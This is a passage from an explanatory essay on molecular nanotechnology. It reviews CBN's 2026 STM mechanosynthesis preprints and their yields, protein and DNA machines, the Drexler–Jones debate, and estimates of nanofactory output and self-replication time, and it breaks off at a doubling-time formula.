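In the May 2026 preprint *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported using the same tool to deposit its two carbon atoms on a silicon surface. They first removed two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough in the surface, which left two silicon atoms free to form new bonds. Then they brought the tool up to these silicon atoms.

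In their simulations, the end carbon bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. When the probe pulls back, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks. The carbon pair stands on the silicon for a moment, then tips over and bonds to the other bare atom, bridging the trough.

Simulations of the older dimer tool had disagreed about which bond would break, and calculation gave little guidance here either. Cowie and colleagues computed a strength of 5.200 eV for the germanium-carbon bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon-carbon bond. If the weaker bond always broke, this tool would keep its carbon, but in practice it nearly always released it. The difference of 0.06 eV is smaller than the errors that Merkle and Freitas had expected in such calculations, so it took an experiment to show which bond breaks. The result also answers Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for this fragment on this surface.

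Cowie and colleagues then repeated the operation to make larger patterns, including an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs in the X are close together but not bonded to one another. To bond one pair to another, they used a loaded tool to add two carbon atoms to a pair already in place, forming a chain of four. Nobody had reported this four-carbon structure on silicon before.

They measured the yield on a sequence of four steps that ends with two such chains side by side, eight carbon atoms in all.

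| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to a chain of four | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of these, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site. Eleven were one-off accidents that the experimenters could not explain. One unwanted carbon structure turned up repeatedly, but only in the last step. Cowie and colleagues suggest that either the incoming carbon bonded to the finished chain beside it, or the new chain bonded to that chain as it settled.

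The last step had only 32 trials, and its interval overlaps the others, so the lower yield could partly be due to chance. The recurring mistake is more worrying because crowding is a plausible cause. When there is more carbon around the reactive end of a fragment, there are more places within reach where it can bond incorrectly. A solid block of diamond-like material would be far more crowded than two short chains.

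Cowie and colleagues identified these structures mainly from STM images. They matched the images to simulated ones, ruled out known defects and checked that the tool's own image had changed as expected. Their case for the carbon pair is strong, partly because others at CBN had made the same structure on silicon by a different method. The case for the four-carbon chain is a little weaker because its simulated image contains a dark line that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution.

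### A different tool for bare silicon

On silicon without the hydrogen layer, the tool was much less predictable. In the June preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) aimed it at the middle of a pair of surface silicon atoms, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent). In the most common other outcome, the bond to germanium held and the tool came away with a silicon atom attached.

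A placed carbon pair could also settle in any of three positions, so Blue and colleagues could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five operations in a row. With a 54 per cent chance of success at each step, all five would succeed about one time in 20. The team made a number of unusual structures from carbon pairs and missing silicon atoms, but partly by accepting whatever arrangement resulted.

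The same tool worked 93 per cent of the time on one surface and 54 per cent on another. The hydrogen layer blocks most of the places where a carbon atom could bond, and the two bare sites form the one place where it should. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool. In a factory, every step would therefore have to leave the workpiece in a suitable state for the next one.

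Blue and colleagues also redesigned the tool to remove atoms instead of adding them. They replaced the germanium atom that holds the head with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of that bond from 5.21 to 5.49 eV, and they shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K, and it never left its carbon behind.

The researchers credit the improvement to replacing a single atom. They are probably right, because the stronger bond explains the result well, but they changed the legs at the same time and did not report testing each change separately. Even if all 163 attempts count as one series, the failure rate could be close to 2 per cent.

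With the new tool, the researchers cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten missing silicon atoms at 77 K. Once, an operation dislodged an extra silicon atom and left it on the surface. They found it in the image and removed it with another tool. This was a very simple case of error correction, and building anything large would require something like it.

### How yield falls with the number of steps

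The four yields in the May experiment look high, but they have to be multiplied. If each step succeeds or fails independently and nobody repairs a mistake, the chance of getting the whole eight-carbon pattern right is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About three attempts in ten would therefore fail at some step. Because the yields are uncertain, so is this figure. The low ends of all four confidence intervals would give an overall success rate of about 45 per cent and the high ends about 86 per cent, though the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low. The calculation also excludes failures in preparing the site and removing the iodine, which the yields do not cover.

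The average yield over all 351 attempts was 93.2 per cent. The table shows the chance of a flawless result at that yield and at three higher ones.

| Yield per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 49% | 0.08% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
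| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Building Drexler's million-atom assembler at two atoms per step would take half a million steps. Even if only one step in a million failed, about four in ten assemblers would contain a mistake. At CBN's present yields, a 200-atom structure built without repairs would come out right less than once in a thousand tries.

Repairing failed steps would make long sequences much more likely to succeed. If experimenters could detect and undo nine failures in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, the effective yield would rise from 93.2 to about 99.3 per cent, and a 100-step sequence would succeed about half the time instead of almost never. Inverted-mode STM is well suited to repair because it produces an image after every operation. But CBN would need a reliable remedy for each common failure, such as a tool that replaces a wrongly removed hydrogen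 atom, and its three preprints do not demonstrate one.

A finished product may not need to be flawless either. One wrong atom in a structural beam might not matter, but one in a bearing or on a reactive surface might ruin the product. The table gives the chance that a product has no errors at all, which is the strictest test.

### Small, cold, slow and on silicon

The experiments differ from the diamond factories of *Nanosystems*. The surface is silicon, which has the same crystal structure as diamond but weaker bonds and more widely spaced atoms. The products are carbon pairs and short chains lying in a single layer, and the carbon atoms in such chains lack diamond's four single bonds. So far, CBN has controlled only the approach of the tool in three dimensions, although the technology site Hackaday described the products as 3D structures in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures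 Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026).

CBN placed carbon only at 4 K, where heat causes very little random motion. By the spring formula, the tool's random motion would be more than four times as large at 77 K and nearly nine times as large at room temperature. The silicon-removing tool worked well at 77 K, but it is unknown whether the carbon tool would. The placed carbon would also have to survive the warming. Cowie and colleagues saw their carbon pairs last for days to weeks, but kept them at 4 K throughout.

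Each molecular tool works only once. After it has donated its carbon, it stays on the wafer and the probe moves on to another, whereas Merkle and Freitas planned to reload empty tools. Supply would not be a serious limit for small structures. Assuming four usable molecules in each square of wafer 200 nanometres across, half a million would fit on a patch about 0.07 millimetres wide. But organic chemists have to make every molecule, and a factory meant to copy itself would need to make its own tools or import them.

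Cowie and colleagues do not report their speed, but their procedure must be slow because they take an image after each small increase in depth. If each step took ten minutes, for illustration, half a million steps would take nine and a half years of continuous work on one microscope. Automation could help, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates single molecules. Large output would still require a great many tools working at once.

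CBN has now removed hydrogen from silicon and placed carbon pairs on it, which are two of the three main operations in the minimal toolset of 2008. Huff and Wolkow's group did the third, adding hydrogen, in 2017 with a conventional probe. These results add about three reactions to Smalley's "very, very short list" of reliable ones, but none of the three has a comparable demonstration on diamond.

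### What others make of it

All of these results come from one company. Everyone who wrote the June preprint works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on parts of the method and wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The data are not public, though Blue and colleagues invite academics to request them.

Peer review of the two 2025 preprints was still incomplete in the summer of 2026. Thanabalasingam's *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (2026), an abstract for a talk on 25 June, lists the December preprint as submitted for peer review. CBN's poster for EIPBN, a nanofabrication conference, lists both preprints as submitted. Future Timeline (2026), a website that follows technology, noted in June that the carbon-placement paper had not yet gone through review. Blue and colleagues used Microsoft Copilot to simulate referees' comments on their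 draft, but this does not replace peer review.

No other laboratory seems to have announced a replication by early October 2026. Repeating the work would take a cryogenic STM that can hold and bake the silicon probes, and a supply of the tool molecules. Barrera and colleagues describe the probes and sample preparation in detail, and a patent covers the synthesis, so a well-equipped surface-science group could try. Until one does, the yields depend on CBN's own classification of its images. The experiments are nonetheless more credible than a bare announcement, because the preprints count failures as well as successes and one reports a yield of only 54 per cent.

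Published reactions have come mostly from people with a stake in the idea or from outside the field. The fullest is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication whose readers hope that molecular machines will repair frozen patients. It argues that the results give Drexler substantial support against Smalley, and that the fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems in these limited systems. It lists reloading, longer structures, automatic correction, parallel operation and independent replication as open questions. Wang is more generous, estimating that CBN has met 60 to 70 per cent of the early requirements in a published roadmap for a molecular workstation, but he concedes that diamond surfaces and an integrated workstation are still missing.

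Commenters on the forum Hacker News were divided in much the same way. gene-h (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, the thread about the May preprint, called the work a very basic demonstration of something many people had doubted was possible. Another user considered it pure research, with practical uses more than a decade away, because one microscope probe adds atoms one by one and nobody could run enough probes at once. A user posting as jeremybarton, the name of one of the paper's authors, replied that the basic science was done and the next problem was making many manipulators. He admitted that "we're... not actually great at building lots of manipulators", and suggested proteins and folded DNA as one way to get the first ones.

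## Proteins and DNA as a starting point

A factory based on CBN's method would need a vast number of probes, which physicists prepare one at a time. A test tube, by contrast, can hold trillions of copies of a molecule that folds and assembles itself, and chemists can make a trillion with little more effort than a thousand. Many researchers would therefore start with such molecules and use them to build stiffer machines.

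Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls starting with proteins and DNA the soft pathway and work with probe microscopes the hard one. It lists both Drexler and Richard Jones, a British physicist and one of Drexler's most careful critics, among those who find the soft pathway more promising. The two disagree about whether soft machines could ever build the hard, dry ones that Drexler wants.

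### How a ribosome follows instructions

A bacterial ribosome is a little over 20 nanometres across. Its instructions are a strand of messenger RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit, which biologists write as letters. Each group of three letters, called a codon, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop".

Adapter molecules called transfer RNAs bring in the amino acids. One end of an adapter pairs with a particular codon, and the other end carries the matching amino acid, which an enzyme has attached beforehand. Adapters bump into the ribosome at random, and most don't fit the codon being read. When one fits, the ribosome holds it so that its amino acid is next to the end of the growing chain. A bond forms between them, and the ribosome moves along three letters. At a stop codon, it releases the chain.

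A bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second, and perhaps one in every 1,000 to 10,000 is the wrong one. A protein of 300 amino acids therefore takes about 20 seconds to make, and 74 to 97 per cent of the copies contain no mistakes.

Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow a program. Given different RNA, the same ribosome makes a different protein, such as a motor, a fiber or a catalyst. The ribosome holds the two reacting ends in place, but random motion delivers the amino acids and folds the finished chain, so *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* is only partly right to describe protein synthesis as positional assembly.

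The range of products is narrow because a ribosome makes one kind of bond and always adds to the end of a chain. Researchers can give it more kinds of building blocks, but it still joins them into chains. In 2025 Wesley Robertson, Jason Chin and colleagues in Cambridge reported a bacterium whose whole genome uses only 57 of the 64 codons, so that the other seven could be assigned to new building blocks.

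Folded proteins can build materials that the ribosome that made them cannot. Enzymes build cellulose, and single-celled algae called diatoms use proteins to shape glass shells from silicic acid dissolved in water. Drexler's plan relies on this ability.

### Drexler's stages

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that engineers could learn to design proteins without being able to predict how natural ones fold. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, an engineer would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. The folding of natural proteins is harder to predict because evolution does not select for predictability.

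He wrote that a sceptic would have to believe that protein design would stay infeasible, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines from tougher materials. Researchers now design new proteins routinely, thanks largely to AI, and cells are full of protein machines. Nobody has yet shown that protein machines can build the second generation.

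In *Nanosystems*, Drexler planned backwards from the finished factory. He wanted to begin with blocks that assemble through random motion, or with small blocks that a mechanical device puts in place. These would form simple machines that work in liquid. The simple machines would then build machines with a chemically inert interior, where diamondoid chemistry could take place. Large factories would be the last stage.

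In a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, Drexler (2015) sketched an early machine of this kind. It is a box 50 to 100 nanometres wide, folded from protein or DNA, that moves a tool in three directions over a platform. The tool only activates chosen sites, rather like taking the caps off pegs, and building blocks drifting in the liquid attach wherever a site is open. The operator then flushes in another kind of block and activates other sites. Light of three colours drives the motors. Each motor contains hundreds of weak light-sensitive molecules, so a few broken ones do little harm.

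The sites are about a nanometre apart, which makes accuracy much easier. By the spring formula, a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre gives a typical error of 0.13 nanometres at room temperature. Reaching a neighbouring site would take an error eight times as large, and Drexler put the chance of that below one in 10¹⁴. He hoped to keep the overall rates of missed and misplaced blocks below one in a million. The carbon dimer reaction needed a stiffness of about 110 newtons per metre, more than 400 times as much, to reach one error in a million.

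Drexler presented this as one option among many. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* (2023) collects six designs, including a molecular breadboard, proteins arranged along a controllable DNA backbone, and an artificial ribosome.

### From wet to dry

Protein machines generally need water, but the most reactive tools for building diamond cannot survive in it. The bare carbon atom on CBN's tool has an unpaired electron and would react almost immediately with surrounding molecules. A protein machine would therefore have to build a sealed chamber that keeps water out and lets feedstock in, and equip it with an arm far stiffer than any of the machine's own parts.

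*Nanosystems* describes a machine that could work once this had happened. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, fits in a cube 100 nanometres wide, and floats in a liquid containing its feedstock. The chemistry takes place in an inert space inside. Drexler allowed one error per 100 million operations. If building one took one operation per atom, about four in five of these machines would have no errors.

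But this machine is itself made of diamondoid, so something softer has to build the first one. A gradual approach seems the most plausible. Among proteins, horn is 16 times as stiff as DNA and silk is 160 times as stiff, according to Lewis (2009) in *Productive Nanosystems as a Milestone Toward Geoethical Nanotechnology*. DNA could provide the layout and protein the working parts, and these might then make a mineral such as the glass that diatoms form in water, though diatoms make shells rather than machine parts such as bearings. A machine made of precisely shaped glass might be stiff enough for harder chemistry. Each of these steps would still need its own tools and reactions.

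Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a list he wrote for Drexler's supporters, includes the problem of getting feedstock into a clean interior. In a later interview, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he said he knew of no progress on it. GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014) reports that he found the way from soft machines to hard ones "completely unclear", though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

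Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water would have ruled out this route. In a 2004 letter, reprinted that year in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But in a more recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he still describes a long chain of remaining developments and expects several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering.

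### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones argued in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) that Drexler's designs work against the physics of very small things. He summarised the argument in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), using the popular image of a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. At that size viscosity matters far more than momentum, so water behaves like thick syrup. Water molecules constantly knock the submarine about (Brownian motion), and its own parts bend and shake. Surfaces also attract each other so strongly that the submarine would probably stick to the first one it touched.

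Cells use these effects. Brownian motion brings amino acids to the ribosome without a conveyor belt. Attraction between matching surfaces assembles the ribosome itself. The US National Academies point out that its 55 or so proteins and several RNA molecules will put themselves together in a test tube. Jones concluded that evolution has adapted life extremely well to conditions at this scale, and that engineers should copy its methods. He also expected rigid machines to have trouble with friction, sticking and close tolerances.

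Drexler had answered part of this in 1981 by arguing that evolution can take only small steps. If nature used every useful design, he wrote, bone would be a better structural material than graphite composite, and the wheel would be useless. In reply to the 2004 article, he complained that Jones had criticised an artist's picture of a submarine and ignored the analysis of friction and thermal motion in *Nanosystems*. He expected mature molecular machines to differ from living ones as much as a jet differs from a bird.

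In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones accepted that Drexler knew about these effects, but objected that Drexler tries to engineer around them while cells use them. He argued that Drexler's approach was the least likely to deliver results, not that the machines break any physical law. In 2008, however, *IEEE Spectrum* gave his article a subtitle saying that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", as Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* notes.

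In another reply, Jones pointed out that a design is optimal only for a particular environment. Life suits warm water, and he did not rule out that Drexler's machines could work at 3 K in an extremely good vacuum. CBN placed its carbon pairs at about 4 K in a vacuum, so those results fit Jones's view as well as Drexler's. Similar results at room temperature would be harder to reconcile with Jones's view.

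A participant in the discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed out that probe microscopes already position atoms at room temperature despite thermal motion. But a microscope is a large instrument on solid supports, and Jones was worried about machines whose parts are all tiny. The spring formula suggests that a small arm would also work if it were stiff enough. Friction between small moving parts is a separate question, and Drexler's answer to it is based on calculation.

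Jones has the better argument about where to begin and about any machine that has to work inside a body. He is less convincing when he treats biology as close to optimal, because a sealed, dry factory was never an option available to evolution.

### DNA machines

In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology used a method called DNA origami to fold a long strand of DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across. He added some 200 short strands, called staples, which stick to separate places on the long strand and pull those places together. Covalent bonds run along each strand, but only hydrogen bonds hold one strand to another, as *Constructing Large 2D Lattices Out of DNA-Tiles* explains. Hydrogen bonds are much weaker than covalent ones, so the structure comes apart in a hot enough solution.

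DNA can also follow a simple program as it assembles. In *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles* (2004), Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree made small DNA tiles that grew into a pattern of nested triangles, because each tile tended to stick only where its edges matched its neighbours. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the tiles were wrong. Even at 1 per cent, a patch of 200 tiles would be flawless about 13 per cent of the time. By 2019, Damien Woods, Erik Winfree and colleagues had reduced the error rate of such tiles to below one in 3,000. At one in 3,000, about 94 per cent of 200-tile patches would be flawless.

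Several groups have since built devices that move. Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich made a DNA arm that swings over a plate when electrodes change the electric field, and used it to carry molecules and small particles. Lulu Qian's group at the California Institute of Technology built a DNA walker that wanders at random over an origami sheet, picks up two kinds of cargo and leaves each kind at its own destination.

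David Leigh's group in Manchester built a machine that bonds amino acids together in a chosen order. A ring is threaded onto a molecular rod that carries the amino acids in that order. Each amino acid blocks the ring until a reactive arm on the ring removes it and adds it to a growing chain. This strips the rod, so each machine works only once, whereas many ribosomes can translate the same strand of RNA.

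| Machine | Size | Speed | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich arm (2018) | 25 nm arm on a 55 nm plate | Changes position within milliseconds | Electrodes under computer control |
| California walker (2017) | Takes 6 nm steps | About 5 minutes a step, and a day to sort six molecules | Cargo already placed on the sheet |
| Manchester ring (2013) | A few nm | About 12 hours per amino acid | Amino acids already in order on the rod |
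| Bacterial ribosome | Just over 20 nm | 15–20 amino acids a second | Loaded adapters from the cell |

The ribosome is more than half a million times faster than the Manchester machine. The Munich arm moves at about the thousand steps a second that Drexler wanted for his motors, but nobody has used it to build a solid product site by site. A machine like Drexler's 2015 design would have to combine the arm's speed with the Manchester machine's ability to make bonds, at an error rate neither group aimed for.

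Engineers can also borrow working parts from cells. Jones's article describes how the groups of Carlo Montemagno and Harold Craighead mounted a rotary motor from living cells on a nickel post and attached a propeller about a thousand nanometres long to the motor. The propeller turned when they added ATP, the cell's usual fuel. Jones thought that borrowing parts in this way was the quickest way to get sophisticated nanomachines.

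### Copying from prepared parts

Some DNA structures can copy themselves in a limited sense. In 2017 a New York University group led by Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin reported DNA origami rafts that copy a pattern. A seed structure attracts matching rafts from the solution, ultraviolet light bonds the new rafts to each other, and heat separates the copy from the seed. The group made more than seven million copies in 24 cycles, or about 1.93 for every parent in each cycle.

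In 2023 members of the same group described a DNA robot, about 100 nanometres across, that folds to bring separate parts together in three dimensions. The robot grips and aligns the parts, ultraviolet light welds them together, and the robot releases the product. It can also make copies of itself. The researchers supplied the parts and controlled the light and temperature.

An RNA molecule that Edoardo Gianni, Philipp Holliger and colleagues in Cambridge reported in early 2026 does more of the chemistry. It is only 45 letters long and can build both a copy of itself and its complementary strand, which serves as the template, by joining ready-made pieces of three letters each. After 72 days the yield was about 0.2 per cent. When it made the complementary strand from a random mixture of pieces, it got 94.1 per cent of the letters right. At that rate, only about one strand in 15 would have no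 mistakes.

All these systems depend on people to make complicated parts for them. In *Engineering an Escherichia coli strain for production of long single-stranded DNA*, even a plain origami tile took a long strand from engineered bacteria, staples from a commercial supplier, and about 41 hours of cooling in steps. *Isothermal self-assembly of multicomponent and evolutive DNA nanostructures* describes a simpler folding process, in which origami forms at a steady 25 °C, but people still have to make the strands.

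The bacterium *E. coli*, which has more than 4,000 genes, can make its own amino acids, RNA, DNA and ribosomes from sugar and simple salts. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut another bacterium down to 473 genes. It still grew and divided, but only in a rich broth that supplied many of the molecules it could no longer make. Copying from raw materials takes far more machinery than copying from prepared parts, so a DNA raft that doubles in every cycle is weak evidence that a molecular factory could do the same with crude feedstock.

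### Organisms as the machinery

Some people think the diamondoid stage may be unnecessary. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay whose author admits knowing little physics, argues that engineered life could have much the same practical effects. Organisms already build large things from common materials, and DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, enough to hold a great many plans. The essay imagines a social species that instinctively builds power stations and chip factories.

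A commenter suggests growing a mass of fly-sized creatures and merging them, through something like metamorphosis, into large "biorobots" that AI would control remotely. Insects can multiply within days, so the biological part could grow very fast.

Industry already uses organisms in this way on a modest scale. Engineered bacteria and yeast have made insulin for decades, in steel tanks that people build, sterilise and supply with nutrients. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues reported clusters of frog cells that swim and push loose cells into piles, some of which grow into new swimming clusters. The researchers had to supply the loose cells, and they kept the process going for only a few generations.

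The biorobots would have to do far more than any of these. Another commenter objects that millions of merging insects could produce too much waste heat, and that real flies learn little that an AI would need. A gram of DNA could hold the plans of a power station, but that doesn't show that biorobots could build one, because nobody knows how to write a genome that makes an animal carry out such plans.

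Humans use tools to smelt steel and make silicon chips, which no organism can do inside its body. Engineered organisms might also use tools, so their own chemistry doesn't limit what they could eventually make. It does limit how fast the whole system could grow, because even if the workers doubled in days, their furnaces, mines and chip plants would still take the usual time to build.

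## From single reactions to a factory that copies itself

In his 2001 *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley calculated how much a single assembler could make, generously assuming that it could place a billion atoms a second. At that rate, placing a mole of atoms (about 6 × 10²³, or 12 grams of carbon) would take 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years.

Proponents accept this arithmetic and have published more pessimistic versions of it. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003), who was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, assumed that a device could place a million atoms a second and calculated that it would need more than a billion years to make one gram. He gave the figure to explain why large products require a great many devices.

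Making a kilogram of diamond in an hour would take about 14 million billion devices, each placing a million atoms a second. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thousands of molecular arms could fit in a cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). At one thousand per cubic micron, the devices would fill about a tablespoon. Building them, feeding them, cooling them and putting their tiny products together is much harder than finding room for them.

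### Joining small blocks into larger ones

The usual answer to the last of these problems is convergent assembly. Machines at the bottom of the factory build tiny blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. Drexler gave the example of robots that assemble a car from a thousand pieces, after smaller robots have assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones. Each level makes the pieces about ten times as wide, so ten levels lead from molecules to the car, or from the width of an atom to about three metres.

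In Phoenix's version, eight cubes join in each round to make a cube twice as wide. The smallest cubes, which he called nanoblocks, are 200 nanometres across. After 19 rounds, 144 million billion nanoblocks form a cube of diamond 10.5 centimetres wide, weighing about 4 kilograms. Interlocking ridges hold the blocks together, so these later stages involve no chemistry.

Big machines move slowly, but they have few pieces to move. The last machine in Phoenix's factory handles only eight. He estimated that a block would spend a few seconds travelling through all 19 stages, so nearly all of the production time is spent making the nanoblocks. The whole factory therefore takes about as long to make its product as one device at the bottom level takes to make one nanoblock.

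### The factory in *Nanosystems*

The factory Drexler proposed in 1992 would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how it would work. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism selects the right ones and orients them. They pass to molecular mills, where moving belts bring reactive parts together and each station on the belt repeats a single reaction. The mills produce blocks about a micron wide, which programmable arms join together. If the factory can make all of its own components, it could build a second factory in about an hour.

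The book's opening list of claims, which Rintamaki quotes, gives slightly more cautious estimates of up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to make a kilogram and the same to double the stock of equipment.

This factory would give out power, because its feedstock is rich in hydrogen, and combining that hydrogen with oxygen releases energy, as burning does. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a technical book by Freitas, sets out Drexler's energy balance, in which making each kilogram of diamondoid releases about 15 megajoules (MJ) of usable energy and the machinery turns 3 MJ of that into heat. At a kilogram an hour, the factory would produce about 0.8 kilowatts of heat and have 3.3 kilowatts to spare, though the later stages of assembly would use some of that.

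The 3 MJ figure is a demanding assumption. Pulling the germanium tool away from its carbon dimers would take about 20 MJ per kilogram. To limit losses to 3 MJ, a factory using that tool would have to recover at least 85 per cent of this work, as a spring returns energy when released. A very stiff mechanism might recover that much. In a looser one, the tip would snap between positions and the energy would become heat.

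Phoenix admired Drexler's design but considered it incomplete. It leaves out the operations that join the blocks, the robots that would perform them and the means of controlling those robots, and it describes the layout only in general terms.

### Phoenix's tabletop factory

Phoenix tried to fill in these gaps by assuming the hardest part, a working fabricator. This is a programmable device about the size of a nanoblock that can do all the necessary chemistry and build small machines as complicated as itself. He based it loosely on an assembler that Merkle proposed in 1999. He acknowledged that nobody had a complete design for such a device, but assuming one existed let him work out what the rest of the factory would look like.

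The result is a box a little under a metre long and wide and about 40 centimetres deep. It weighs roughly 9 kilograms and is mostly empty space. It makes 4 kilograms of product in three hours while drawing about 200 kilowatts, roughly what 160 average American homes use.

| | Drexler (1992) | Phoenix (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 kg in about 1 hour | 4 kg in about 3 hours |
| Mass of factory | About 1 kg | About 9 kg |
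| Heat per kg of product | 3 MJ | 500 MJ |
| Power | Gives out about 3 kW | Draws about 200 kW |
| Time to build a second factory | About 1 hour | 9–12 hours |

The two heat figures differ by a factor of more than 160, although the two men agreed about the basic technology. Phoenix estimated that each atom would require about 4,000 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules) for friction and control signals, 1,000 for chemistry and 1,000 for computing, and he rounded the total up to 10,000 to be safe. Drexler's 3 MJ per kilogram equals only 60 zeptojoules per atom.

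Part of the gap arises because a mill repeats one motion, whereas a fabricator receives separate instructions for every atom, about 400 bits each by Phoenix's estimate. Freitas and Merkle's proposed assembler falls between the two. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they assume it loses the full energy of every bond it makes and call its efficiency very low. That loss is at least 56 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

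Phoenix got his three-hour figure by adjusting an estimate by Merkle. Merkle had calculated that his assembler would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid, and that its mechanism could run about ten times faster without this limit. He later told Phoenix that, with care, it should be able to run a hundred times faster, which would cut the time to about 15 minutes. Phoenix called three hours plausible but conceded that he could not defend the figure.

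The layout, the number of stages, the flow of coolant and most of the mass are therefore calculated, so another engineer could check them. The fabricator, its speed and its energy use are assumed, and the figures for output and copying time depend directly on them. If the fabricator took 30 hours to make a nanoblock, the factory would be ten times slower, even if the rest of the design were correct. Drexler's figure of one hour also depends on reactions that nobody has carried out. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by Freitas and Merkle's research group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, describes similar machines fed on natural gas, propane or acetylene, but gives no comparable figures for speed or power.

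### Why small machines should copy themselves faster

If a machine's parts move at the same speed whatever its size, the time it needs to process its own mass shrinks in proportion to its length. A robot arm a metre long might need a month to assemble its own weight in parts. If the arm and the parts were scaled down to a thousandth of their length, the arm would make the same number of motions, but each would cover a thousandth of the distance, so the job would take about 43 minutes. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* makes the same argument and adds that each operation also takes less energy.

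A machine that places atoms one at a time gains even more from being small, because it has fewer atoms to place when it copies itself. Halving its length cuts the number of atoms to an eighth and halves the time needed to place each one, so it could copy itself 16 times faster.

The scaling argument is sound as mechanics, but it assumes that small machines can move as fast as large ones. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that smaller machines generally operate faster, citing kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. A person walking takes only about two steps a second, but kinesin's steps are 8 nanometres long, nearly a hundred million times shorter than a person's, so it travels at under two microns a second. To match walking speed, it would have to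 take more than a hundred million steps a second.

Drexler would reply that kinesin is soft and works in water, whereas stiff machinery in a vacuum could move far faster. That may be true, but those speeds are calculated for machines that don't exist, and biology offers little support for them.

Two other things limit the gain from shrinking the arm. A smaller arm of the same shape is less stiff, so heat moves its tip further off target, and halving its length increases the error by about 40 per cent. A smaller arm can also bring the molecules together faster, but it doesn't speed up the reaction itself.

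Drexler's billion-atom replicator, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in about 17 minutes. In a later account quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he put the time at under 15 minutes and the population at trillions after little more than ten hours. Because the population doubles with each round of copying, ten hours at 15 minutes a copy would produce 1.1 trillion replicators, 16 times as many as at 17 minutes. These replicators would together weigh only about 20 milligrams.

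The arm itself is quick to copy. Drexler's telescoping arm has about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls and power supply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites his estimate that such an arm could process its own mass in about 5 seconds. Phoenix's fabricator would take three hours to process its own mass. It places atoms about one-eighth as fast as Drexler's arm, which places a million a second. But most of the difference comes from the fabricator's mass, which is about 350 times that of the bare arm because it has to include everything the arm needs to work.

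A bacterium shows the same pattern. A ribosome's proteins contain roughly 7,500 amino acids, so a ribosome that links 20 a second could make the proteins for another ribosome in about six minutes. But *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double even in ideal conditions, because it has to copy the rest of the cell too.

### Thirty doublings

If a stock of self-copying machines doubles every T hours, the time it needs to grow from mass m to mass M is

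t = T · log₂(M/m)

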